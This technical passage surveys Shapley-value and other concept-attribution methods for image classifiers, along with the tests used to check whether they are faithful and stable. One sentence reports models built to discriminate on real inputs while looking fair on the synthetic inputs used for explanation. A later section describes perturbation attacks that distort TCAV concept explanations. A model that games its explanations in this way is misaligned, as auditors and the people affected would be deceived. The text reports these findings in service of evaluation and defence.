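Even exact shares can mislead, because the Shapley formula assumes that each concept can be present or absent on its own, that every combination of concepts has a meaningful value, and that averaging over all the orders in which concepts can be added answers the analyst's question. Concepts that usually occur together, such as stripes and a horse-like body, can violate all three assumptions.

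### Removing the stripes but keeping the body

ConceptSHAP removes a concept by deleting its score, but the scores of related concepts may still contain the same evidence. Suppose the vectors for stripes and body have an inner product of 0.4, and a patch scores 0.8 for stripes and 0.6 for body. Deleting only the stripes score leaves the body score at 0.6, whereas subtracting the stripes component from the patch's activations would lower it to 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.28. The coalition "body without stripes" therefore still contains evidence of stripes, because more than half of the body score comes from the stripes direction.

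A payoff is also hard to interpret if the coalition describes something that never occurs. Data that include horses and tigers contain examples of horse-like bodies without stripes and stripes without horse-like bodies. If the classifier only separates zebras from parrots, the data contain neither, so a fixed surrogate has to extrapolate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with three features, one of which is the product of the other two. Replacing the product while keeping the other two creates an impossible input. Concept discovery can cause the same problem if it returns "stripes", "horse-like body" and "striped flank" as separate concepts, since no animal has stripes and a horse-like body but no striped flank.

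The artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates also make deception possible. Slack and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the models' explanations looked fair.

To check for extrapolation, an analyst can count the validation images that score high for one concept and low for another. If only 3 of 500 striped images lack a horse-like body, the payoff of stripes alone depends mostly on extrapolation. Refitting the surrogate for each coalition avoids this extrapolation, but it can credit concepts that the classifier ignores.

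The average over orders may not be what the analyst wants to know either. Only the contribution of stripes when added to the other 52 animal concepts shows how much the surrogate would lose without them. That contribution has a weight of just 1/53, or 1.9%, because every coalition size has the same total weight. Adding stripes to the empty coalition, which shows how useful they are by themselves, has another 1.9%. Coalitions of sizes in between have the remaining 96%.

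Averaging doesn't remove the effects of correlation. *Feature Importance* (2023) finds that Shapley values sometimes reduce the distortion from correlated inputs but don't fix it. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. This would not help with stripes and body, because both result from the animal's species and neither causes the other.

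### Equal shares from opposite games

In each of these games, the empty coalition has a payoff of 0 and both concepts have a share of 0.5.

| Game | Payoff, A alone | Payoff, B alone | Payoff, both | Loss if A is removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Full redundancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Addition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A bar chart of the shares would look the same for all three games, but removing A eliminates the whole payoff in the exclusive-or game and changes nothing in the redundant game. If A and B were background cues that a developer wanted the classifier to stop using, the developer would need to remove only one of them in the exclusive-or game but both in the redundant game.

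The interaction between concepts A and B is $v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\emptyset)$, which measures how much A's contribution changes when B is present. A positive value means the concepts reinforce each other, and a negative value means they overlap.

With more than two concepts, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the coalitions of the others. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gives the general formula, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999. For a pair of concepts, it is

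$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

In the zebra game, the index equals the joint amounts, which are −0.1 for stripes and grass and +0.1 for stripes and body. These amounts can't be determined from the shares alone.

Other indices differ when three or more concepts interact. Suppose three concepts are worth 1 together and 0 in any smaller coalition. The formulas in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) give each pair 1/2 under the Shapley interaction index, for a total of 1.5, and 1/3 under the Shapley-Taylor index, for a total equal to the payoff. Analysts should therefore say which index they used. They also shouldn't add interactions to the ordinary shares, which already include each concept's part of the joint effects.

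Interactions are worth reporting when a leading concept contributes a very different amount to the empty coalition than to the full set of other concepts. Fifty-three concepts form 1,378 pairs, so it makes sense to report only the pairs among the top few. If the analyst has already enumerated every coalition, the interactions require no further evaluations. With sampled payoffs, interactions are noisier than shares because each term combines four payoffs instead of two.

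### Objections to the axioms

Kumar and colleagues question whether the Shapley axioms, particularly additivity, are suited to explaining a model. Without additivity, the other axioms would allow a rule that gives nothing to players that contribute nothing and splits the payoff equally among the rest. This rule would be useless for explaining a linear model, since a feature with a weight of 100 would get the same share as one with a weight of 1.

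They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some non-linear models. If the output is the product of independent features that each average zero, it averages zero whenever any feature is unknown. Only the full set of features has a nonzero payoff, so every feature gets an equal share. With two features equal to 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each gets 5. This is a defensible way to divide credit, because neither feature contributes anything without the other, but it doesn't show which feature affects the output more. Adding 1 to the smaller feature raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to the larger raises it by only 1.

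A related objection is that Shapley values don't show how to change an outcome. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x=1$ is 2, so $x$ gets a share of 2 there. The output is already at its maximum at that point, so raising $x$ further would lower it, although the positive share might suggest the opposite. Likewise, a positive share for grass doesn't mean that more grass would raise the probability of "zebra".

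People also tend to want to know why a model predicted one class rather than another, such as "zebra" rather than "horse", whereas Shapley values usually explain the difference from an average output. Kumar and colleagues credit Merrick and Taly with one solution, which is to choose the comparison explicitly. An analyst could use the difference between the zebra and horse logits as the payoff and take the baseline scores from photographs of horses. The shares then explain the relevant contrast, but they are still averages over many coalitions.

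*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) objects that Shapley values can give a nonzero share to a logically irrelevant feature. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 for unstriped animals on grass and 1 for all other animals. For a striped animal on grass, the stripes guarantee the prediction, so the grass is logically irrelevant. If the four combinations of stripes and grass are equally common, the grass still gets a share of −0.125, because it lowers the expected output when the stripes are unknown. The paper also proves that irrelevant features can have larger shares than relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to coalitions that shouldn't count. The objection is decisive for someone who wants to know what guarantees a prediction, but less so for someone interested in which concepts affect the output on average.

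### The dispute over removal

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the uniqueness theorem can't justify any particular explanation, because researchers have defined the payoff in many ways. Some retrain the model without the missing features, some average its output over possible values of those features, and others replace them with baseline values.

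Two kinds of averaging have caused the most disagreement. Conditional removal replaces absent features with values from inputs that match the present features. Interventional removal, also called marginal removal, draws the replacements from all inputs.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that uses only one of two perfectly correlated features. In the zebra example, suppose half of the images have both stripes and a horse-like body, the rest have neither, and the classifier outputs 1 for stripes and 0 otherwise. For an image with both, the payoffs and shares are as follows.

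| Removal | Neither known | Stripes known | Body known | Both known | Share of stripes | Share of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

With conditional removal, the body gets half the credit even though the classifier ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi observed the same effect in a linear model of diabetes, where seven of the ten features had zero weight but still got non-zero shares.

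Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional removal. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers given to the model. The features may be correlated in the world, but the numbers are separate causes of the output, and an analyst can change one without changing the others. Measuring an input's effect on the output therefore requires breaking the correlation. They warn programmers not to "improve" SHAP by replacing its interventional approximation with a better conditional estimate.

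They also reject the complaint that two features with the same value can get different shares in a model that simply adds them. They reply that the feature whose value is further from its average contributes more to the output's deviation from the average.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional removal a catch-22, since the first can credit unused features and the second creates unrealistic inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model, which calls for interventional removal, or true to the data, which calls for conditional removal.

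Their first example is a model of loan defaults. Setting the features with the highest interventional shares to their averages lowered applicants' predicted risk far more than doing the same to the features with the highest conditional shares. For a linear model, though, a feature's interventional share is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average, so the test favoured interventional removal.

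Another example involved 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response. Conditional shares identified more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. Conditional removal can also show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its designers excluded.

Papers still disagree about which removal method to use. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) holds that the differences between these methods are "in no sense normative", so the choice depends on the purpose. *InstaSHAP* (2025) prefers conditional removal because baseline and marginal methods overemphasize the model's algebra and underemphasize the statistics of the data.

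### Which objections grow stronger for concepts

The variety of possible payoffs is a bigger problem for concepts than for input features, which come with the model. The analyst chooses the concepts, layer, threshold and surrogate, and each choice can change the shares.

The argument for interventional removal is also weaker for concepts than for input features. An analyst can change an input feature and run the classifier again. A concept score in ConceptSHAP is measured from the classifier's activations, and only the surrogate takes it as an input. Shares computed with a fixed surrogate are therefore true to the surrogate and only indirectly true to the classifier.

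Refitting the surrogate has the same advantages and drawbacks as conditional removal. Strict conditioning does not work for individual images. Concept scores are continuous, so often no other image has exactly the same score. Knowing any one score then identifies the image, and all the concepts get equal shares, as Sundararajan and Najmi show for input features.

Unrealistic coalitions are also harder to notice in activations than in pixels. A photograph with grey squares looks odd, but it is hard to tell whether a set of altered activations could come from a real image.

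The objection to additivity applies equally to concepts, but disappears when the payoff is linear in the concept scores. The problems with human interpretation may be worse for concepts, because people also supply the labels. Kumar and colleagues cite interviews and a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for use. In another case, managers accepted a model because its important features matched their intuitions. People may accept a model for the same reason when its explanation of "zebra" includes a concept labelled "stripes", even if the patches nearest to that concept also contain other patterns.

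### Other rules and what they measure

A TCAV score depends on how often the class output $h_k$ has a positive slope along the concept vector $c$. The slope is

$$\nabla h_k(\Phi(x))\cdot c$$

The method uses the original classifier and needs no surrogate or coalitions. But a concept can score zero when a redundant concept has already raised the output to its maximum, as can also happen with WWW's scores for neurons.

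*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* uses only concept labels and the classifier's predictions. It derives its measures from three requirements:

- the effects on individual examples add up
- splitting one example into two identical ones with the same total probability changes nothing
- the score is higher when the concept and the prediction agree

The class-conditioned measure is the average concept value among images that the classifier assigns to the class, and the concept-conditioned measure is the average prediction among images with the concept. Both use +1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose a classifier labels 10 images "zebra", all 10 have stripes, and the only other striped images are 10 images of tigers. The class-conditioned measure is 1 because every predicted zebra has stripes. The concept-conditioned measure is 0 because only half the striped images are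 predicted zebras. The paper interprets these values as showing that stripes are necessary for the prediction but not sufficient. However, both measure association, so a background that appears in every image labeled "zebra" would also have a class-conditioned score of 1, even if the classifier ignored it.

The paper links TCAV to necessity and the completeness score to sufficiency. The link to TCAV applies only to a version that averages slopes at the last layer, and it requires a decision threshold of at least $1-\epsilon^2/8$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. For an error of 0.2, the classifier may predict "zebra" only when the cosine between the image's activations and the class's weight vector is at least 0.995. Few classifiers are likely to meet this condition, so a high TCAV score is weak evidence that a concept is necessary.

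*CRAFT* (2022) scores concepts with total Sobol indices. The analyst randomly varies the strengths of the concepts, rebuilds the activations and runs the second part of the classifier. If $Y$ is the output and $U_{-i}$ the strengths of all concepts except $i$, the index is

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid U_{-i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

A concept's total Sobol index is the fraction of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is fixed. *FACE* (2025) uses these indices instead of TCAV scores, citing evidence that they estimate importance better.

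If the two concepts in each earlier game occur independently, each half the time, each concept's total index is 2/3 in the exclusive-or and redundant games and 1/2 in the addition game. The indices therefore sum to 4/3, 4/3 and 1. A sum above 1 shows that the concepts interact, because each interaction counts towards every concept involved, but it doesn't show whether they reinforce each other or overlap. The index also has no sign, so a concept that lowers the zebra logit can score as high as one that raises it.

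The least core divides the payoff so that no coalition gets much less than it could earn alone. It finds shares $x_i$ and the smallest shortfall $\varepsilon\ge 0$ such that

$$\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every coalition }S$$

In the zebra game, the smallest possible shortfall is 0.05. Grass then gets 0.05, but stripes can get anything from 0.45 to 0.55, and the body gets the rest of the 0.90. The analyst needs another rule to choose one solution.

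*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses the least core to study contextual distractors, regions that lower the class logit when added to the rest of the image. Such a region may raise the logit when little else is visible, and the Shapley value counts those increases. In the least core, the other regions' shares must sum to at least the payoff of those regions without the distractor, minus $\varepsilon$. The distractor's share is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ plus its contribution to the full image, which is negative.

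In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a large part of the rest of the image lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, while its least-core value was 0.85. For a flag on a flagpole, the values were 3.76 and 1.77. The least-core values were lower in both cases but still positive. Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately selected regions that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, so the results don't show how common such regions are.

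The choice among least-core solutions can make a distractor look helpful. In a six-player game in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026), the Shapley value gives each of two distractors 3. One least-core solution gives them 5 and −25, while others give each −10. These least-core solutions all give the pair −20 in total.

These experiments used image patches, and the researchers sampled the constraints because there were too many coalitions to include them all. With ten or fewer concepts, an analyst who has already stored every coalition's payoff can solve for the least core exactly. If a concept has a large positive Shapley value but gets little or negative credit in every least-core solution, the analyst should check whether adding it to all the other concepts lowers the payoff.

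| Rule | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | average contribution over all orders | combines different kinds of interaction |
| TCAV | how often a small step raises the class output | ignores the size of the change |
| Total Sobol index | how much the output varies with a concept | has no sign |
| Least core | a division that leaves no coalition far short | often has many solutions |
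| Class-conditioned measure | how common a concept is among predicted members of a class | measures association only |
| Concept-conditioned measure | how often the classifier predicts the class when a concept is present | measures association only |

### What a share lets an analyst say

Suppose stripes have a ConceptSHAP share of 0.10 for "zebra" in a balanced 50-class problem where the classifier's accuracy is 0.9 and chance accuracy is 0.02. Class payoffs divide recall by the difference, 0.88. The share therefore means that, with this list of concepts and these validation images, adding stripes raises the surrogate's recall for zebras by 0.10 × 0.88, or 8.8 percentage points, on average over all orders of adding the concepts.

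A concept's Shapley share averages its contribution over different sets of the other concepts. A share of 8.8 points for stripes therefore doesn't mean that recall would drop by 8.8 points without them, because that drop depends only on what stripes add when all the other concepts are present. Even if 8.8 points is a tenth of the total, stripes don't necessarily explain a tenth of the zebra predictions. A concept with a share of zero may still have an effect, since positive and negative contributions can cancel. The shares also don't establish that the original classifier relies on stripes, even if the surrogate model does.

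A ConceptSHAP share averages over many changes to a list of scores and measures how often the surrogate is correct. It does not measure a concept's causal effect on the classifier's prediction. For stripes, that effect is the difference between the classifier's output for a photograph and its output after someone changes only the stripes.

Calling the method causal would require knowing how the concepts causally affect one another, which is usually unknown for discovered concepts. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses this kind of knowledge about features to estimate their total effects on a prediction, then separates direct from indirect effects. In LIBERTy's generated texts, where Toker and colleagues did know the causal structure, ConceptSHAP ranked the concepts no better than chance.

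## Testing whether the shares reflect the classifier

A chart that gives stripes a share of 0.10 for "zebra" can be wrong because of the estimator, the surrogate or the label. If the analyst sampled too few coalitions, the true share might be 0.06. If the surrogate relies on stripes and the classifier doesn't, the share may be accurate for the surrogate but not for the classifier. And if the vector called "stripes" also matches fences and window blinds, the share measures the contribution of a broader pattern than stripes.

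| Error | Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator misses the true share | Repeat the estimate with new coalitions, and compare it with exact shares on a smaller game | Shares or ranks change from run to run |
| The surrogate misrepresents the classifier | Compare their predictions on held-out images, before and after changing a concept | They disagree, or only one reacts to the change |
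| The label misdescribes the vector | Score new images that people have labelled for the concept | The vector misses clear examples or matches unrelated images |

Evaluating more coalitions doesn't reduce the surrogate's error. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, show that an explanation's error on the classifier's output is at most the surrogate's error plus any amount by which the attributions fail to add up to the surrogate's output. Exact Shapley shares always add up, so only the surrogate's error remains. If the classifier's zebra logit for a photograph is 12 and the surrogate's is 9, the shares and the baseline still total 9.

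Checking a label requires images that the analyst didn't use to choose it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, add a test of whether the concept is easier to detect than the class it explains. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms. A classifier is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising a bathtub if it is worse at recognising bathtubs.

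### Random concepts as a control

Surrogate error is the hardest of the three to detect because the usual measure of a surrogate's quality can be high even for meaningless concepts. Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation faithful if a surrogate given only the explanation reproduces the classifier's output. They tested three measures of this faithfulness on explanations whose quality they controlled.

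The classifier was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. Each explanation gave every class one concept. In the perfect explanation, the concept vector was the class's own weight vector from the final layer, scaled to length one, and the importance score was that weight vector's original length. A second version kept these vectors but used random importance scores. The fully random version used random vectors too. A sound measure should score the perfect explanation best and the fully random one worst.

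The table shows how often each surrogate predicted the same class as the classifier, averaged over ten random seeds. SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness) is the measure that Kumar and Ahuja propose.

| Measure | Perfect | Random importance scores | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's, trained to match class probabilities | 9.02% | 9.02% | 97.6% |
| ConceptSHAP's, trained to match logits | 6.13% | 6.13% | 6.1% |
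| ICE's | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

In the first row, randomising the importance scores didn't change the ConceptSHAP or ICE measure, because neither uses those scores. A sound measure would have changed. An analyst could shuffle the shares among the concepts and report the same completeness score, so the score can't be used to detect wrong shares.

The 9.02% probably reflects poor training rather than a flaw in the definition of completeness. As Kumar and Ahuja describe it, the learned map turns a single score $p$ for a class into an activation vector, whose inner product with the class's weight vector $f_i$ gives the logit. The map $p \mapsto p\,u$ would reproduce the classifier exactly if $f_i \cdot u = \lVert f_i \rVert$ for every class. These are 101 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns, so a suitable $u$ exists as long as the weight vectors are linearly independent.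 The completeness score is defined by the best possible map, so the perfect explanation should score 1.

The 97.6% agreement rate is harder to dismiss. Kumar and Ahuja call it unintuitive and don't explain it, but the definition allows random concepts to score well. At a layer with 512 numbers, for instance, the inner products with 512 random vectors almost always determine the activations completely, so a flexible map can recover everything the classifier needs. The agreement rate also doesn't reflect large errors in the surrogate's logits, which were off by 168 on average for the fully random explanation, compared with about 2 for the perfect one.

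### A linear test of the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for a measure. The surrogate should be simple, because it represents the calculation a reader must make to get from the explanation to the prediction. The surrogate should also use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores. The measure should count errors on all classes, not only the predicted one.

SURF's surrogate multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds the results. For class $i$ with $K$ concepts,

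$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the concept score and $\alpha_{i,k}$ the importance score. If the last layer keeps separate image positions, the formula also sums over those. It has nothing to train and needs about 200 arithmetic operations per image in the control experiment, whereas ConceptSHAP's learned map has about a million parameters and needs 205 million operations.

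Two metrics compare the surrogate with the classifier over the test images $V$ and all $C$ classes:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{|V|\,C}\sum_{x \in V}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat y_i|, \qquad \text{EMD} = \frac{1}{2|V|}\sum_{x \in V}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |q_i - \hat q_i|$$

Here $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are logits, and $q_i$ and $\hat q_i$ are the corresponding probabilities. MAE is the average absolute error per logit. EMD is the probability that must move between classes to make the predictions match. If the classifier gives "zebra" 0.9 and "horse" 0.1 while the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4, the EMD is 0.3. Both metrics are needed because averaging over logits dilutes errors on the predicted class, while the probabilities can be close even when most of the logits are wrong.

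Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven discovery methods, each with five concepts per class. CDISCO, the only one not described so far, finds concept vectors by singular value decomposition and scores them with gradients. The results for the ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Method | Logit error (MAE) | Probability error (EMD) | Same class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
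| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful, since even the best one misplaces about a fifth of the probability. ConceptSHAP did about as badly as the control experiment's fully random explanation, which had a logit error of 3.17 and a probability error of 0.883. ConceptSHAP also matched the classifier's choice only 1.1% of the time on VGG11 and 9.7% on Inception-V3. In a test on about 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces, its accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 96.6% for MCD.

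### What a defender of the learned map could answer

ConceptSHAP's poor results partly reflect how Kumar and Ahuja adapted it. They corrected a third-party version of the code, searched for 100 concepts shared by all classes, and kept only the five with the largest shares for each class. The method had optimised all 100 concepts to work together through the learned map, so they lost much of what it had learned by discarding the map and, for each class, 95 of the concepts.

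A more basic objection is that a Shapley share isn't a weight. Suppose a classifier separates zebras from horses by stripes alone. Knowing the stripes score helps the surrogate recognise horses, because horses have none, so stripes get a positive share for "horse". SURF would use that share as a positive weight, and the horse logit would rise whenever stripes appeared. Shares are also on the wrong scale. ConceptSHAP shares usually sum to about 1, while logits can span a much wider range, so a surrogate built from shares tends to give every class a similar probability. CRAFT's results suggest the same problem: its surrogate picks the right class 90.6% of the time but has almost the same probability error as random concepts. MCD and HU-MCD avoid the problem because their importance scores come from the classifier's own weights.

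The control also favours SURF, because the "perfect" explanation is the final linear layer, which a linear surrogate reproduces by construction. The test applies only to that layer. The classifier is non-linear between an earlier layer and the output, so a linear surrogate could fail there even with the right concepts. Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work. They also say that a faithfulness score needs to be paired with a separate test of whether people understand the concepts.

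These replies weaken the case against the shares, but they don't show that a high completeness score is evidence of good concepts. A high score shows that the concept scores contain enough information to predict the class, but scores computed from random vectors can contain it too. If a map can decode the class from random concepts, Shapley shares will divide that success among them in the same way as among real ones. People who read a share of 0.5 as "stripes push the prediction towards this class" also rely on the assumption that SURF tests, so the low SURF scores give them reason to doubt that reading.

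Kůr and colleagues offer evidence that analysts often don't need a learned map. They fitted 5, 25 or 50 concepts to a ResNet-50 with five discovery methods, four of which rebuild the activations linearly. Training new prediction heads on the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with rebuilding the activations and running the classifier's second part. Near the output, a linear reconstruction therefore loses little accuracy and leaves less room for a flexible map to compensate for poor concepts. Their experiments cover one classifier and don't use ConceptSHAP's threshold and rescaling, which could make a linear map less accurate.

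### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion and insertion tests described for image segments also apply to concepts. *FACE* removes concepts from the classifier's activations, or adds them to blank activations, starting with the most important. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls quickly during deletion and recovers quickly during insertion.

The analyst has to run these tests of concept shares on the original classifier, because removing a concept's score from the surrogate would only recompute a coalition's payoff in the game used to compute the shares.

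Removing a concept from a classifier is hard, partly because subtracting it can leave activations that no input could produce. Suppose a layer outputs the activations (0.9, 0.1), and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The concept score is 0.62, and subtracting that much of the concept leaves about (0.53, −0.40). If the layer sets negative values to zero, as many do, no photograph can produce the −0.40. The classifier's response to these activations may then have nothing to do with the concept. Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable for this reason, and also because a baseline such as zero may remove too little of a concept or damage others.

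A test called ROAR retrains the classifier on the altered inputs, so its results describe the retrained network rather than the original. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes another problem, which researchers found with a test called ROAD. The shape of a deleted region can reveal the class, as when a zebra-shaped hole suggests that the image showed a zebra.

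These choices can change which method appears more faithful. Grobrügge and colleagues found HU-MCD more faithful than MCD in a deletion test, but Kumar and Ahuja, using SURF, found this only for small numbers of concepts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses eight criteria and argues that disagreement among them should be expected, because "faithful" doesn't specify which changes to make or which outputs to compare.

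A deletion test can still expose a bad ranking if it includes a control. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the three highest-scoring concepts with three random ones that also contribute positively to the prediction. Removing the top three lowered accuracy to 12.87%, while removing the random ones lowered it only to 47.80%. Keeping only the top three gave 79.16% accuracy, against 54.91% for the random ones. Both removals alter the activations, so damage from unfamiliar inputs can't easily explain the whole gap. However, the model is designed to predict from concepts, so deleting them is more natural there than in an ordinary classifier.

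*COCKATIEL* (2023) tested its concept ranking on a film-review classifier, using random and reversed rankings as controls. Removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices worked better than removing them in random order and much better than removing them in reverse. The control should match the size of the change as well as the number of concepts, since removing a concept with high scores removes more of the activations.

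Insertion doesn't always add evidence independent of deletion. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gradually fades out one concept for deletion and fades it back in for insertion, so both tests use the same altered activations in opposite order. When several concepts are ranked, the tests differ because deletion removes the top concepts and insertion keeps only those.

The analyst should compare the drop in the classifier's accuracy when a concept is removed with the drop the surrogate predicts for the same removal. The size of the classifier's drop alone doesn't test the concept's share, because removing one of two redundant concepts changes nothing. If removing stripes lowers the surrogate's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.80 but the classifier's from 0.90 to 0.50, either the surrogate poorly approximates how the classifier uses stripes or the deletion has damaged more than the stripes.

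### Transplanting a concept

Replacing a concept's score with one from a real input is a less artificial test than setting it to zero. *Why Fake?* (2026) tries this on a detector of faked media. The paper splits an input's activations into concept coefficients and a remaining base, combines one input's base with another's coefficients, and runs the rest of the detector on the result. In 87.34% of cases, the prediction matched the one for the input that supplied the coefficients. If the detector has two equally common outputs, chance agreement would be 50%.

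Adding or removing concepts also corrected 99.8% of misclassified samples, but this is weaker evidence because a large enough change in many directions might flip a prediction. The transplant limits the coefficients to values that occur in practice, although their combination with another input's base may still be unusual. An analyst can also transplant a single concept, for example by giving a zebra photograph the stripes score of a horse photograph and leaving everything else unchanged.

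### Attacks on the concept examples

An attacker can also alter an explanation without changing the classifier or the images it classifies. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the example photographs that define a concept in TCAV. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which moved the photographs' activations towards the average of other images.

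In the untargeted attack, the other images were unrelated to the concept. An attack on pictures of stripes can then keep TCAV from detecting the importance of stripes for "zebra". The targeted attack moved pictures of corgis towards honeycomb textures, which raised the TCAV score of "corgi" for the class "honeycomb". How well the attacks worked depended on the class, concept and layer. For example, the score of "scaly" for green snakes barely fell at one layer but fell sharply at another.

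Changes made to attack one network often worked on others. Pictures of stripes altered to attack Inception-V1 also lowered the importance of stripes in MobileNetV2 and in a vision transformer, except in one of the transformer's layers.

Brown and Kvinge repeated each measurement with 70 different sets of random photographs, and the effect remained. Retraining the concept vector with new random photographs, as Kim and colleagues recommend, is therefore unlikely to reveal the attack. Testing the vector on clean pictures of stripes from another source is more likely to reveal it, because a vector that has moved towards something else should detect those stripes less accurately.

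Brown and Kvinge also tested a method that generates an image, guided by a concept, to show what a neuron responds to. The distance between two normal runs was 0.26. Random noise in the example pictures increased it to between 1.14 and 1.21, almost as much as the attack, which gave 1.34 to 1.39.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that the concept vector can also depend strongly on the random photographs, which are rather arbitrary. They demonstrate an attack that exploits this dependence.

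Neither study attacked ConceptSHAP. Shapley shares for hand-labelled concepts would be vulnerable to such attacks, because changing a concept's vector changes its scores and therefore every payoff that includes them. Discovered concepts don't depend on a small set of examples, but an attacker might alter the images the analyst uses for discovery.

### Stability across data, seeds and layers

Explanations can change considerably even without an attacker. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A method that names individual neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names for the two collections.

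They also trained a TCAV vector for each of 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with average scores of 92.0 and 88.1 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Yet the two vectors for each concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine below 0.1.

Activations have many dimensions, so two very different vectors can separate the same images and detect the same concept. A low cosine similarity between the vectors therefore doesn't prove that the shares will differ. Comparing the concept scores they give to the same held-out images is a better test. If the scores are strongly correlated, a surrogate gets similar information from either vector, although deletion along one could still affect the classifier differently from deletion along the other.

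*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) compares vectors for the same concept across training runs and states that unstable gradients can reverse the sign of a TCAV attribution. The ConceptSHAP results for film reviews give one share per concept, without reporting how it varies across seeds.

Concept discovery adds another source of variation, because a new seed can change which concepts serve as players in the Shapley calculation. If one run finds two vectors for stripes, they split the credit, and averaging only the best-matching vector's share across runs understates the importance of stripes. The analyst should group such duplicates before comparing runs, and do the same when comparing layers, since a neighbouring layer may split or merge concepts.

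### A checklist for concept shares

The cheapest checks come first, so that an analyst can stop early if one fails.

1. Check the sum. The shares should equal the payoff of all concepts minus the payoff of none. A mismatch, like the one in the film-review results, points to an error in the calculation or to payoffs from different surrogates. A match is weak evidence, because some estimators force it.

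2. Run a random-concept control. Replace the concept vectors with the same number of random unit vectors, train the surrogate in the same way and recompute the completeness score. If random concepts score nearly as well as the real ones, use a simpler map, such as a linear one, or fewer concepts. Repeat this with several random sets.

3. Repeat the discovery. Use at least five seeds, and a second set of images if possible. Match concepts by their scores on the same held-out images, and report how often each one reappears. A leading concept that appears in only two of five runs shouldn't be the main finding.

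4. Add error bars. They should cover the sampled coalitions, the choice of validation images, and the seeds for discovery and surrogate training. As with sampled orders, judge a ranking by the difference between two shares within each run.

5. Measure held-out agreement. Compare the surrogate's labels and probabilities with the classifier's, class by class. If they often disagree on a class, leave out the shares for that class or present them only as a description of the surrogate.

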